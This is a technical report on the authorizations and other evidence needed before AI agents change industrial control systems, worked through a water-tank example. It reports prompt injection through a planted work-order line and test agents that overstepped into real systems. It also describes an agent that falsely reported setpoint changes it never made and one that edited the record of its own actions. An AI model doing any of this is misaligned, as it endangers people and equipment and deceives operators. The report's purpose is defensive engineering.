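# Evidence required before an AI agent acts near industrial control systems

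## What does it mean for an AI agent to act near an industrial control system?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or changes physical equipment and processes, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the breakers of a power grid. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process, including the controllers, operator screens, supervisory software and devices in the plant. Most commands in an ICS come from people or from fixed programs that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. AI agents are a newer source of commands. An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools, such as a database query or a message that moves a valve. Companies have begun to connect AI to industrial plants, sometimes letting it send commands, and their engineers must decide what evidence to require before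 an agent changes anything there.

### The parts of a control system

A buffer tank, which stores water between a supply and its users, can show how the parts work. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 20 m² and a high limit, the highest level the plant permits, of 4.5 m. The level reading is 3.0 m. Water flows in at 200 m³/h and flows out at 200 m³/h or more.

A sensor measures a physical property, here the water level or the flow in a pipe. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, acts on the process. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads the sensors, runs a stored program and drives the actuators. Together they form a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), non-binding guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes how the loop works. The controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the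 target value) and sends the resulting command to the actuator. On the tank, the setpoint is an inflow of 200 m³/h, and the PLC adjusts the inlet valve until the flow meter shows that figure. Some loops repeat every few milliseconds, others every few minutes. Loops can also be nested, with a measurement in one determining the setpoint of another, so changing a single number can affect distant parts of a plant.

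Operators monitor the process and change setpoints on a screen called the human-machine interface. A database called the historian stores the plant's past measurements. Supervisory software connects many controllers, either across a wide area, as on a pipeline, or within one site, such as a refinery.

Hazardous processes often have a further layer of protection, the safety instrumented system (SIS), which brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable it. Engineers traditionally kept the SIS physically separate from everything else. NIST notes that some modern designs let the SIS and the ordinary controls exchange data, or even combine them in one device, which may put an agent on the control network much closer to this last layer of protection.

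The Purdue model sorts this equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, and Level 1 holds the PLCs and other local controllers. Level 2 holds the operator screens and supervisory software for a single process or line. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, used for email, planning and purchasing. Large language models, the kind of AI model behind most current agents, typically work at Levels 4 and 5, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with US and foreign partners.

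### Why safety and availability come before confidentiality

Office network security is usually concerned mainly with who can read the data and whether it is correct. For OT, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, because OT controls physical equipment. An outsider who learns that the tank stands at 3.0 m can do little harm with that information, but a wrong valve position can flood a building. Many industrial processes also run continuously, and their owners have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, so they often can't restart a machine to fix a problem, as an office would. NIST gives the example of a power grid whose supervisory system loses its microwave link. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit may have to go offline, which can unbalance the grid and cause a blackout that reaches refineries and water treatment plants.

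Manual operation is a weaker fallback than plant managers tend to assume. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, surveyed 696 practitioners in 2026. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 15% of them said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. Every security chief who answered a smaller companion survey expected the plant to keep running through a complete failure of office IT. About a third of the practitioners' organizations had suffered a cyber incident in the past year, and 72% of those incidents caused downtime. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) adds that 13% of respondents reported an effect on safety, up from 8% a year earlier, and that the longest shutdown lasted a year. These figures cover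 cyber incidents, not mistakes by AI agents, but a shutdown affects customers the same way whatever its cause.

A bad command can therefore do harm even when every protection works. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), an account of a separate SANS survey on AI, describes two ways a setpoint can go wrong. The value may be beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or the change may come faster than the process can absorb and trigger a safety trip or an unplanned shutdown. The trip protects people and machines but still stops the supply. A safeguard can also stop the supply by blocking a command the process needs.

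### A ladder of actions

An agent's possible actions on a plant range from observing it to switching off its protections. The ladder below is an engineering classification of these actions, and no law or standard prescribes it.

| Step | Action | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading data | The agent reads the level from the historian |
| 2 | Recommending | It advises the operator to raise the inflow |
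| 3 | Preparing a change | It fills in a new setpoint, which a person must release |
| 4 | Writing a setpoint | It sends the new inflow target to the PLC |
| 5 | Operating a breaker or valve | It moves the inlet valve directly, outside the flow loop |
| 6 | Changing control logic | It edits the PLC program that positions the valve |
| 7 | Overriding a protection | It disables the shut-off that guards against overfilling |

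With each step upward, fewer safeguards remain to catch a mistake. If the agent changes a setpoint, the PLC still regulates the flow and may reject an absurd value if an engineer programmed it to. A direct valve command bypasses that regulation. An edit to the control logic affects every later command, including operators' commands, so NIST recommends keeping a PLC's physical key switch in the "Run" position except while someone is programming it. An override is more dangerous than it first appears, because it has no effect until the protection is needed.

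A high-impact action is one that can change the physical process, its control logic or its protections, with possible harm to people, equipment or supply. On most industrial processes the line falls between steps 3 and 4, at the first write to a controller. Changing an office's setpoint from 20 to 21 degrees is not high-impact, because it changes a physical process but harms nobody. The same write to a chemical reactor may be dangerous. The classification depends on the effect that can follow without another person's decision, regardless of how the product is labelled. A "prepared" change therefore counts as more than preparation if the plant's software releases it automatically after ten minutes.

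Even reading data needs some care. Many controllers have little spare computing power, and NIST warns that indiscriminate use of office security practices can disrupt their timing. An agent that queried an old PLC hundreds of times a second might well do the same. Reading from the historian instead avoids this problem, but the data may lag behind the process.

### Why "near" is close enough

NIST advises plants that use the Purdue model to set firewall rules that keep Level 4 devices from communicating directly with Levels 2, 1 or 0. An agent on the business network could still cause harm through its indirect connections, which these rules do not cover.

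The simplest way for an agent to affect a plant is through a work order. An agent in the maintenance-planning software writes an instruction to throttle a tank's inlet valve by hand, and a technician carries it out with a wrench, without any command crossing a firewall. Another route is a gateway, a server that passes data between networks. Engineers often install one to bring measurements out of the plant, but if it also accepts writes, it can carry commands in. An agent may also act through an engineer's session. If it runs on a laptop from which the engineer has logged in to the control network, it can use the engineer's access rights to send the programmable logic controller (PLC) commands that look like the engineer's own.

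More than 70% of attacks on OT begin in ordinary IT systems, according to a report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory that Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) summarizes. Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls and so has an interest in the figure, but the SANS practitioner survey is consistent with it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the compromise of credentials shared between IT and OT was one of the survey's two most frequent types of incident, at 31%. Neither source includes data on AI agents, but both show that there is often a path from office systems to industrial equipment, which an agent could follow without malicious intent.

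An agent is near an ICS when some chain of tools, credentials or people leads from its output to the equipment. Owners do not always know whether such a chain exists. In the SANS survey on AI, 26% of the AI deployments in operation could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. According to Help Net Security, one reason for the uncertainty is that these installations typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and none of the parties documents whether the combination can send commands.

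### How far deployment has gone

The most direct figures on agents come from a survey by the analyst firm Takepoint Research on AI in OT cybersecurity. Two security vendors, Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, sponsored it with the trade publication Industrial Cyber. In its July announcement, Nozomi Networks (2026) reports that 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI in production for an OT security function and another 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. Only 11.9% had drawn up and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could affect the physical process, its safety systems or the continuity of operations.

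The 5.0% covers only AI that is used for OT security and acts without a person instructing it at each step, because that is what the questionnaire, Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026), asked about. It includes an agent that sorts alarms about suspicious network traffic but not one that adjusts the inflow of a tank. A security agent can still affect the physical process, for instance if it cuts a controller off from the network because the traffic looks odd. The announcement does not give the number of respondents. The questionnaire included the promise "No vendor agenda", but both sponsors sell protection for OT and would benefit from a finding that safeguards are scarce. The 11.9% is best read as a sign that few plants have done this mapping, not as a measured rate for industry at large.

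Honeywell, another vendor, reports a much higher figure. In its 2026 benchmark report, 23% of respondents use autonomous or agentic operation for threat detection, according to Trend's *Honeywell: 99% expect AI to shape OT cybersecurity in next 2-3 years*, although most of the AI in the report still assists human analysts. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and the gap between 5% and 23% is probably also partly due to how loosely people apply the word "agentic" to products.

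The SANS survey comes closer to measuring AI that works on the process itself. It found that 37% of organizations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimization or process control. That figure includes conventional predictive models as well as agents, so it is only a loose upper bound on the share of respondents deploying or piloting agents. Commercial interests are involved here too. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), the page for the webcast on the results, includes thanks to a sponsor and lists a product marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT as a speaker.

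*Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), written by two employees of an automation firm, places most current industrial deployments in the earliest phase, in which an agent monitors data and a person decides what to do. In its typical example, an agent notices that a machine's failures track operating cycles rather than calendar time and recommends a new maintenance schedule. Krans and Idzikowski expect agents in the next phase to test recommendations on simulated plants, and they think agents that rewrite control logic in real time are further off. They also report that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often without a framework from their employer. Surveys of official deployments will tend to miss this use.

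### One setpoint change and its evidence

Suppose an agent with access to the tank forecasts a rise in demand and proposes raising the inflow setpoint from 200 to 320 m³/h. The change is sensible if demand rises as forecast, but otherwise the surplus stays in the tank and, at the lowest outflow, raises the water to the high limit in 15 minutes. The proposal is therefore high-impact, even though it is an ordinary one on step 4 of the ladder.

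Four kinds of evidence are relevant to whether an AI agent should act near an industrial control system. An evidence item is a checkable record that a condition for acting is met, made by someone or something other than the agent.

- An **authorization** is the grant that says which agent may do what, to which device, within which limits and until when; here it would have to cover this agent, the inflow controller and a value of 320 m³/h.
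- An **approval** is a qualified person's decision to let one particular proposed action go ahead, in this case the step from 200 to 320 m³/h at this tank.
- **Telemetry** is the set of time-stamped measurements and status signals from the equipment, among them the level of 3.0 m and the moment at which the sensor took it.
- An **incident record** describes an open or past incident or near miss that bears on the equipment or the agent, such as a report that the level sensor stuck last week.

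The case for asking for all four items together is an engineering argument, since no single known rule requires the whole set for AI agents. If an item is missing, the action is held or denied. A held action does not run now, but it may run once someone supplies the named missing item and everything passes a fresh check. A denial ends the request, so the agent would have to submit a new one.

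## Why is the agent's own judgement not enough?

An agent that proposes to raise the tank's inflow from 200 to 320 m³/h can usually explain why the change is safe. It may write that the level is 3.0 m, that demand is about to rise and that 320 m³/h is within its limits. If the plant accepted this explanation as proof and let the command through, it would be relying on self-certification. The explanation comes from the same model and inputs as the proposal, so whatever caused an error in the proposal has probably affected the explanation too.

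### Four mistakes an agent can explain convincingly

The agent may be wrong about the state of the plant. Suppose the level sensor has stuck at 3.0 m while the water is at 4.2 m. With the new setpoint and the lowest outflow, inflow exceeds outflow by 120 m³/h, or 2 m³ a minute. The remaining 0.3 m below the high limit holds 6 m³, so the water reaches the limit in 3 minutes. The agent calculates 15 minutes, a dangerous overestimate, because its arithmetic is correct but starts from the wrong level.

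The agent may also misunderstand its task. For example, an operator might ask it to get a tank ready for Saturday, meaning that the tank should be emptied for a cleaning crew, and the agent might fill it instead. The agent may be wrong about its permissions, for instance because its access expired at the end of the last shift. It may also mistake a real tank for a simulated one, since engineers can test agents on simulated plants that use the same names and screens as the real plant. An agent that makes this mistake has no reason to avoid a risky trial.

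Asking the agent to check its own work catches fewer of these mistakes than one might hope. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 proposals rest on a false belief. If the agent rechecks those five from the same belief and passes 90% of them, an average of 4.5 get through. A separate check that misses only 10% lets through an average of 0.5. This improvement depends on the separate check failing for different reasons than the agent does. A fixed rule that reads the same stuck sensor would also pass the 4.2 m tank.

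CISA and its partners warn in voluntary guidance that people may struggle to follow how an AI model reaches a decision, which makes its errors hard to diagnose and audit. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same input can produce different answers, and that a model may lose accuracy when the production process changes. A sound explanation from the agent last month is therefore weak evidence that its explanation today is sound.

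### Instructions inside a work order

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one body of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates orders from information. For example, a contractor's work order for a pump repair might include, below the description, an instruction for whoever processes it to raise the inflow to 320 m³/h and ignore the level alarm until Friday. A technician would probably ask who wrote that, but an agent may carry it out and cite the work order as its reason.

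Security engineers call this prompt injection when someone plants the sentence on purpose, and CISA lists it among the risks that AI brings to OT. The same thing can happen by accident if a planner copies an old work order and forgets to delete a line. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models operating a simulated control room, and 8.7 to 12.1% of sessions with hostile messages ended with the loss of a critical safety function. Reading the agent's explanation is a poor defense, because an agent that has accepted the planted sentence will cite it as a legitimate instruction. Checking the sentence against permissions recorded where the work order's writer cannot edit them would expose it.

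### Error rates in process-control experiments

Most experiments so far have tested agents on faults in simulated plants. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) reports how OpenAI's GPT-4o handled such faults when the plant was described to it in different forms. With a plain-text description, it took all 15 expected actions. With diagrams of the plant's states and piping it took 14, and with simulation code it took 12, missing three pump actions. The model was the same each time, so an agent's error rate at a plant may depend on how the plant's engineers wrote the documentation.

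*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents responded to faults in two simulated processes. In a mixing unit the agents switched pumps and valves on and off, and in a chemical reactor they adjusted setpoints for temperature, level and inflow. A monitoring system located the fault for them, and a simulation tested each proposed action before it took effect. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 60 of 60 runs on the mixing unit and 28 of 30 on the reactor. The weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded in 51 of 60 and 23 of 30.

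On the mixing unit, the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, mostly erred by doing too much. When the main pump had degraded, it activated every device the plan required, but 71 of its 184 activations were extra because it kept switching on the main pump as well. When a sensor was faulty, it chose bypass routes although the normal path still worked. On the reactor, with a cooling valve stuck nearly closed, it succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, and sending its rejected proposals back for correction fixed none of the other six. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can correct passing slips but cannot make up for a model's failure to work out what a fault means. A plant therefore cannot rely on the agent to correct itself when it has misunderstood the fault.

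Having another language model judge each proposal does not always reduce plant stops. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared this with other kinds of checking on a simulated plant that reacts a liquid and then distills it, using 20 fault scenarios and four models. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, 13 scenarios ended in a plant stop when nothing checked its actions, 15 when a language model judged them, and 7 when fixed rules were used. The rules checked whether each action was supported by suitable evidence, within the agent's authority, and consistent with the procedures and limits.

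With so few scenarios, the difference between 13 and 15 stops could easily be chance, but the drop to 7 is harder to explain that way. Better checking could not have helped in four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, because Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action among those they examined that could have saved production.

### A test on real equipment

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. A PLC runs the plant, and several research groups use it every day. In each run, the agent had to raise either the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber or the chamber's temperature, and it could change one setpoint to do so. Every command went through a separate software layer, the enforcement point, which was the last component that could refuse a command before the equipment changed.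 This layer checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently sent the plant a command, and how far and how fast the setpoint had already moved.

The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs, and the layer refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The researchers had deliberately not told the agents which setpoint they could use or what the limits were, so the agents had to learn this from the refusals, and the refusal rate does not measure disobedience. The refused commands were often sensible. Eleven of the fifteen concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. An agent that knows a plant well will tend to try any control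 it considers relevant to its goal, whether or not it has permission to use it.

The agents' reports were worse than their control. In at least four of the 14 runs, they described setpoint changes that they had not made. During one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the controller. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it blamed the plant. An operator who followed only these messages would have believed that the agent had made the changes.

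Joo and Kim also measured how many of the agents' factual claims were supported by the readings and tool results from the same turn. In runs with GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights anyone can download, 24 to 68% of claims lacked support, compared with 4 to 19% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Gpt-5.6-sol was also the primary judge of the claims, but a second model from another company scored the runs almost identically. In two runs, the researchers gave GLM-5.2 current readings at every prompt and asked again when it answered without using a tool. The unsupported share was still 31 to 38%, down from 47 to 59% in comparable runs.

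Agents did not reliably look up past incidents either. In a separate test on the plant's recorded data, they could search its operating journal while diagnosing a problem, but used the search tool in only 4 of 80 trials. An agent that says it knows of no open incident may never have looked for one.

These results come from one plant and a few trials per setting, so the percentages will not carry over to a refinery or a waterworks. That there were false reports at all matters more than how often, because they occurred in a working control loop with a legitimate task and no attacker.

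### When agents exceeded their scope in 2026

The year's best-documented incidents happened in tests of hacking skills and did not involve industrial processes. On 30 July, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during such tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the prompt had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access open. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed.

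The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In every run it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason, and in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it reasoned that this was unacceptable if the internet was real, but it then concluded that everything was staged, partly because the computers showed the year 2026. The third, an unreleased research model, broke into one company's application and stopped once it had evidence that the target was real.

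Anthropic describes the events as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It has an interest in that reading, but the facts it gives largely support it, at least for the early part of each run. The distinction offers a plant owner little reassurance, because Mythos 5 saw the correct date and still took it as support for its false belief. A simulated tank and a real one can also look alike to an agent, so the plant has to provide the record that a controller is live.

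The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This time AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and it had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also suggested that the task couldn't be solved within the rules, but agents overstepped in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

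In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent treated the situation as fiction. Regardless, the agent had write access to the record of its own actions and used it to alter that record. If an agent had the same access at an industrial plant, the record of its actions could not be trusted.

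Four AI laboratories disclosed roughly 30 unauthorized actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. His own count is over 80. His company sells security services, and any such count depends on how an incident is defined, so the figures are only a rough guide. His advice to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, and to rely on logs that the receiving system writes, agrees with what Joo and Kim concluded from their plant.

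None of these accounts documents an AI agent changing physical equipment without authority. In 2026, attackers caused physical disruption at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and at a British gas-turbine plant, which went offline for four days. But according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), nobody has publicly attributed any of those incidents to AI. The closest case is probably the 15 commands for forbidden setpoints on the air-handling plant, all of which the enforcement point stopped. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, since few plants let agents write to controllers and owners may not notice when something goes wrong. The two victims Anthropic had reached when it published its account had not detected the intrusions themselves.

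Late detection is more harmful when agents act quickly. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models got from a first foothold to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

### What if the agent judges better than the operator?

There are serious reasons to trust agents more than this evidence suggests. Models improve quickly, and several of the results above come from older or smaller ones. GPT-4.1-mini made far fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini in the same experiment, and only the most recent of Anthropic's three models stopped, although the company cautions against reading a trend into three incidents. Human operators are fallible too. Vyas and colleagues point to alarm floods, in which many alarms arrive in quick succession and overwhelm operators, and to expertise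 that varies from shift to shift. An agent that has read every sensor may well understand the plant better than a tired operator does.

Leaving such an agent idle also carries risks. In simulations by Vyas and Mercangöz, 18 of 20 faults stopped the plant when no agent intervened. Three of the four models, with a check on their actions, reduced that number to between 5 and 8 and recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss. The baseline was no intervention, so the results do not show that agents outperform human operators, and the dollar amounts rest on assumed prices. Still, refusing a command does not always improve safety.

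Even if an agent misjudges the tank only once in 10,000 proposals, its accuracy does not show that anyone authorised raising the inflow to 320 m³/h. That decision belongs to the shift supervisor, who may have reasons that appear in no data the agent can read. For example, a crew may be repairing a pipe in a trench downstream and have asked for a steady flow until noon. Raising the inflow could flood the trench even if the agent had forecast demand perfectly.

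A low error rate also doesn't show what the plant was doing when a particular command went out. If the tank overflows, the owner needs to know the level at that moment. The agent's statement might be the one in 10,000 that was wrong, and the owner couldn't tell from the statement itself. Operators who could once have spotted the error may also be out of practice by then, since CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand.

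It is useful for an agent to fetch the supervisor's grant and the sensor reading and attach them to its request, provided that the enforcement point checks the original records rather than the agent's summary. A long run of good proposals might also persuade the owner to approve a wider operating envelope, which is the range of devices, values and conditions within which actions need no new approval. The owner would still have to set the envelope's limits, and the tank's instruments would still have to show that the water was within them.

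## What must an authorization contain?

Suppose the tank's owner decides to let the agent raise the inflow setpoint from 200 to 320 m³/h. The enforcement point must check an incoming command against that decision without asking the agent what the owner meant. "The agent may manage the tank" is too vague for this check. A usable authorization states the agent, device, limits and end time, along with a few details that people leave unsaid because a human operator would fill them in from common sense.

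### A login, a permission and authority for one command

A login, such as the tank agent presenting its cryptographic key to the gateway, shows who is connected but not what commands will follow. A general permission links that identity to a type of action, such as writing setpoints at the waterworks. Authority for one command is much narrower. For example, it might allow the agent to write 320 m³/h to one controller between 12:00 and 12:10. People easily confuse the three because an operator who logs in at the start of a shift can often change anything on the screen, and the plant relies on training to prevent most mistakes.

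*A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026) applies this distinction to industrial commands. Whoever holds an operator's session can write to everything that session reaches, however strong the login was. Firewall zones control which computers may communicate but not which values they may send. A change ticket approves a class of work, so Das would accept it as one input to the decision about a command, but not as sufficient authorization on its own.

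Das's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. It is not a standard, and it expires on 28 February 2027. Das, the only author, signs as an independent inventor, mentions a related patent filing and reports no tests, so the requirements are one engineer's proposals. They are still useful because the draft explains in unusual detail how a properly sent command can be the wrong one.

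### How a correctly signed command can be wrong

A digital signature lets the receiver verify that the holder of a particular key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the message was right when it was signed. If the agent's software turns 8.0 into 18.0 before signing, the signature on 18.0 is still valid. An old command's signature also remains valid if someone resends the command. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, often carries little more than a register number and a value, so the controller has even less to check.

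Das works through the first case with a pressure controller called PIC-12. The plant has authorized a setpoint of 8.0 bar, but the command that arrives contains 18.0 bar. The proposed system detects the difference in four steps.

1. A service separate from the agent takes the proposed command and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the device, tag, value, units or operating mode changes. (A tag is the name under which a control system stores one value of a device.)
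2. The service checks the command against the plant's rules, including its permits and interlocks, which are conditions that block an action, such as a closed outlet that stops a pump from starting.
3. If everything passes, the service issues an authority that contains the fingerprint and works only once. In Das's example it lasts five seconds.
4. Immediately before the equipment changes, the enforcement point computes the fingerprint again from the command it has actually received. If the two match, it marks the authority as used and carries out the command in one indivisible step. If they differ, nothing moves.

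The same comparison stops a command sent to the wrong device, so an authorization for PIC-12 fails on PIC-13. In another worked example, the system refuses a command with the correct value because the equipment is still under a maintenance lock.

An expired permit is harder to catch. Das lists the case of a permit that expires while a command is queued, and requires a fresh check of mode and interlocks when the command leaves the queue. However, the draft's sample code checks the permit only before issuing the authority. If the permit expires a second later, the command can still run until the authority's five seconds are up. A plant that adopted the scheme would do well to add the permit to the final check or ensure that no authority outlasts its permit.

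Mismatches of this kind have already occurred in AI agent products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for three such products, all about flaws the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the user's approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. In two of those 12, the user approved an operation on one machine and the product ran it on another. In the other five advisories, the approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewrite of the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, and none involves industrial equipment, so they illustrate the types of error without showing how common each one is.

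### The fields and the errors they prevent

The table lists the fields for the tank. No law or standard prescribes this list for AI agents. Most of the fields appear in Das's draft, but its data format has no field for the person who delegated the authority or for a start time later than the time of issue. This report includes those two for engineering reasons.

| Field | Entry for the tank | Error it prevents |
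|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Tank agent 1, with its own key | Another agent, or a person's open session, sends the command |
| Delegator | Shift supervisor | The agent acts for someone who has no say over the tank |
| Device | Inflow controller of tank 1 | The command goes to the identical controller of tank 2 |
| Tag | Inflow setpoint | The number overwrites another value, such as an alarm limit |
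| Value range | 200 to 320 | An extra zero turns 320 into 3,200 |
| Units | m³/h | The controller reads 320 as liters per second |
| Operating mode | Remote | The agent moves the valve while a technician controls it by hand |
| Start | 12:00 | The flow rises while a crew is still in the trench downstream |
| Expiry | 12:10 | A delayed command arrives when the reason for it has gone |
| Number of uses | One | The command runs again after an operator has lowered the flow |

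The agent needs its own identity, even if it works for only one engineer. If it borrows the engineer's account, the enforcement point can't apply tighter limits to the agent than to the engineer, and the owner can't cut off one without the other. Agents also need identities separate from one another. Das describes a plant that approves one agent to read the historian and then receives a write from a different agent under the same approval.

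An authorization should name the delegator so that the agent isn't given more power than the delegator has. For example, a contractor may be entitled to repair a tank's pump but not to change the tank's inflow, and an agent working for the contractor should have the same limits. The authorization can name a role, such as shift supervisor, so that it remains valid when the shift changes, but the plant must then keep a current list of who holds the role.

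A missing unit can do as much damage as a wrong number. An inflow of 320 with no unit could be read as liters per second, which is 1,152 m³/h. At the lowest outflow, that would fill the remaining 30 m³ below the tank's high limit in under two minutes, if the supply pipe could carry so much. Das also considers commands that look different but mean the same thing, such as 1.5 bar and 150 kPa. The system treats them as equal only if the plant's rules convert the units before it computes the fingerprint. Otherwise it refuses a harmless command, which is a nuisance but safer than acting on a guess that the two match.

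Limiting an authorization to one use matters even for a setpoint. Writing 320 twice leaves the setpoint at 320, but if an operator lowers it to 150 between the two writes, the second write undoes the operator's decision. Repeating a relative command is worse, because an instruction to open a valve by another 5% opens it further each time the network delivers it.

Few plants could issue a new authorization for every small correction, so Das allows an operating envelope that sets a permitted range, a mode and an end time. Each command then needs only a quick local check. Das estimates, without giving measurements, that this check would take well under 1 to 5 milliseconds, and keeps it out of the fast control loops, which stay inside the PLC. The envelope should also limit how fast the setpoint may move and how far it may move in total, as the software layer on Joo and Kim's air-handling plant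 did. A single-use authorization can mostly do without these limits, but under an envelope an agent could switch the inflow between 200 and 320 m³/h every few seconds without leaving the permitted range.

### Permits, locks and change reviews

Industrial plants had several forms of authorization long before AI agents. Each covers less than its name suggests, so an agent that finds one in the files may assume it authorizes more than it does.

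A permit to work lets a crew carry out a specified hazardous job under listed precautions. *Permit to Work Systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), directs assessors to check that a responsible person authorizes the work, that the permit describes the job in enough detail, and that a formal procedure hands the equipment back to operations. The causes of major hazards it lists include permits with wrong information about the job, unauthorized staff performing permit functions, and failure to hand the plant over in a safe condition. A permit to repair the tank's inlet valve does not authorize anyone to operate it, and the valve may still be disassembled when the permit expires, so only the formal hand-back shows that the equipment is ready for use.

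An enforcement point can read permits only if the plant keeps them electronically. The regulator's voluntary permit guidance, HSE (2005), already took electronic systems into account. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* advises companies to assess the risks of moving from paper to software and to train staff in the permit process as well as the interface. It also warns that permits can pile up at the start of a shift. Agents that generate work requests around the clock could easily add to this backlog.

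Lockout/tagout protects people who work on machines. A worker puts a lock (lockout) or a warning tag (tagout) on the device that cuts off the machine's energy. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), a rule from the US workplace safety agency, requires a lock on equipment designed to take one, unless the employer can show that a tag protects employees fully. According to the trade magazine ISHN, only the employee who applied a lock or tag may remove it, with one exception.

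The current text of the rule, eCFR's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2020), counts only mechanical devices as isolation and excludes push buttons and other parts of the control circuit. An agent's stop command travels through that circuit, so it can't replace the lock, however reliable the agent is. The rule's use of the word "authorized" could also mislead a language model. In the copy published by Iowa State University (2019), an authorized employee is a person who locks out or tags out a machine to service it. That status alone does not entitle anyone to start the machine. Removing the lock lifts the prohibition on starting it, but someone still has to decide that the machine should run.

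Management of change governs changes to the plant itself. *Management of Change* (2004), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, quotes a federal safety rule that requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except when a part is replaced with its equivalent. A parallel environmental rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024), lists five matters to settle before a change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, the time it needs, and who must authorize it.

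Such a review could approve a new version of the PLC program for the tank, but it would not approve the commands that the new program later receives. Plants usually treat a setpoint change within established limits as ordinary operation, so the review would not cover the step to 320 m³/h either. Connecting the agent to the controller, however, alters both the plant's technology and its operating procedures, so there is a good engineering case for reviewing the connection as a change.

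### Piper Alpha: the permit that did not reach the operators

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Most of the physical evidence sank, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry did not establish the exact cause. The sequence it considered most likely began with a pump that had two work permits.

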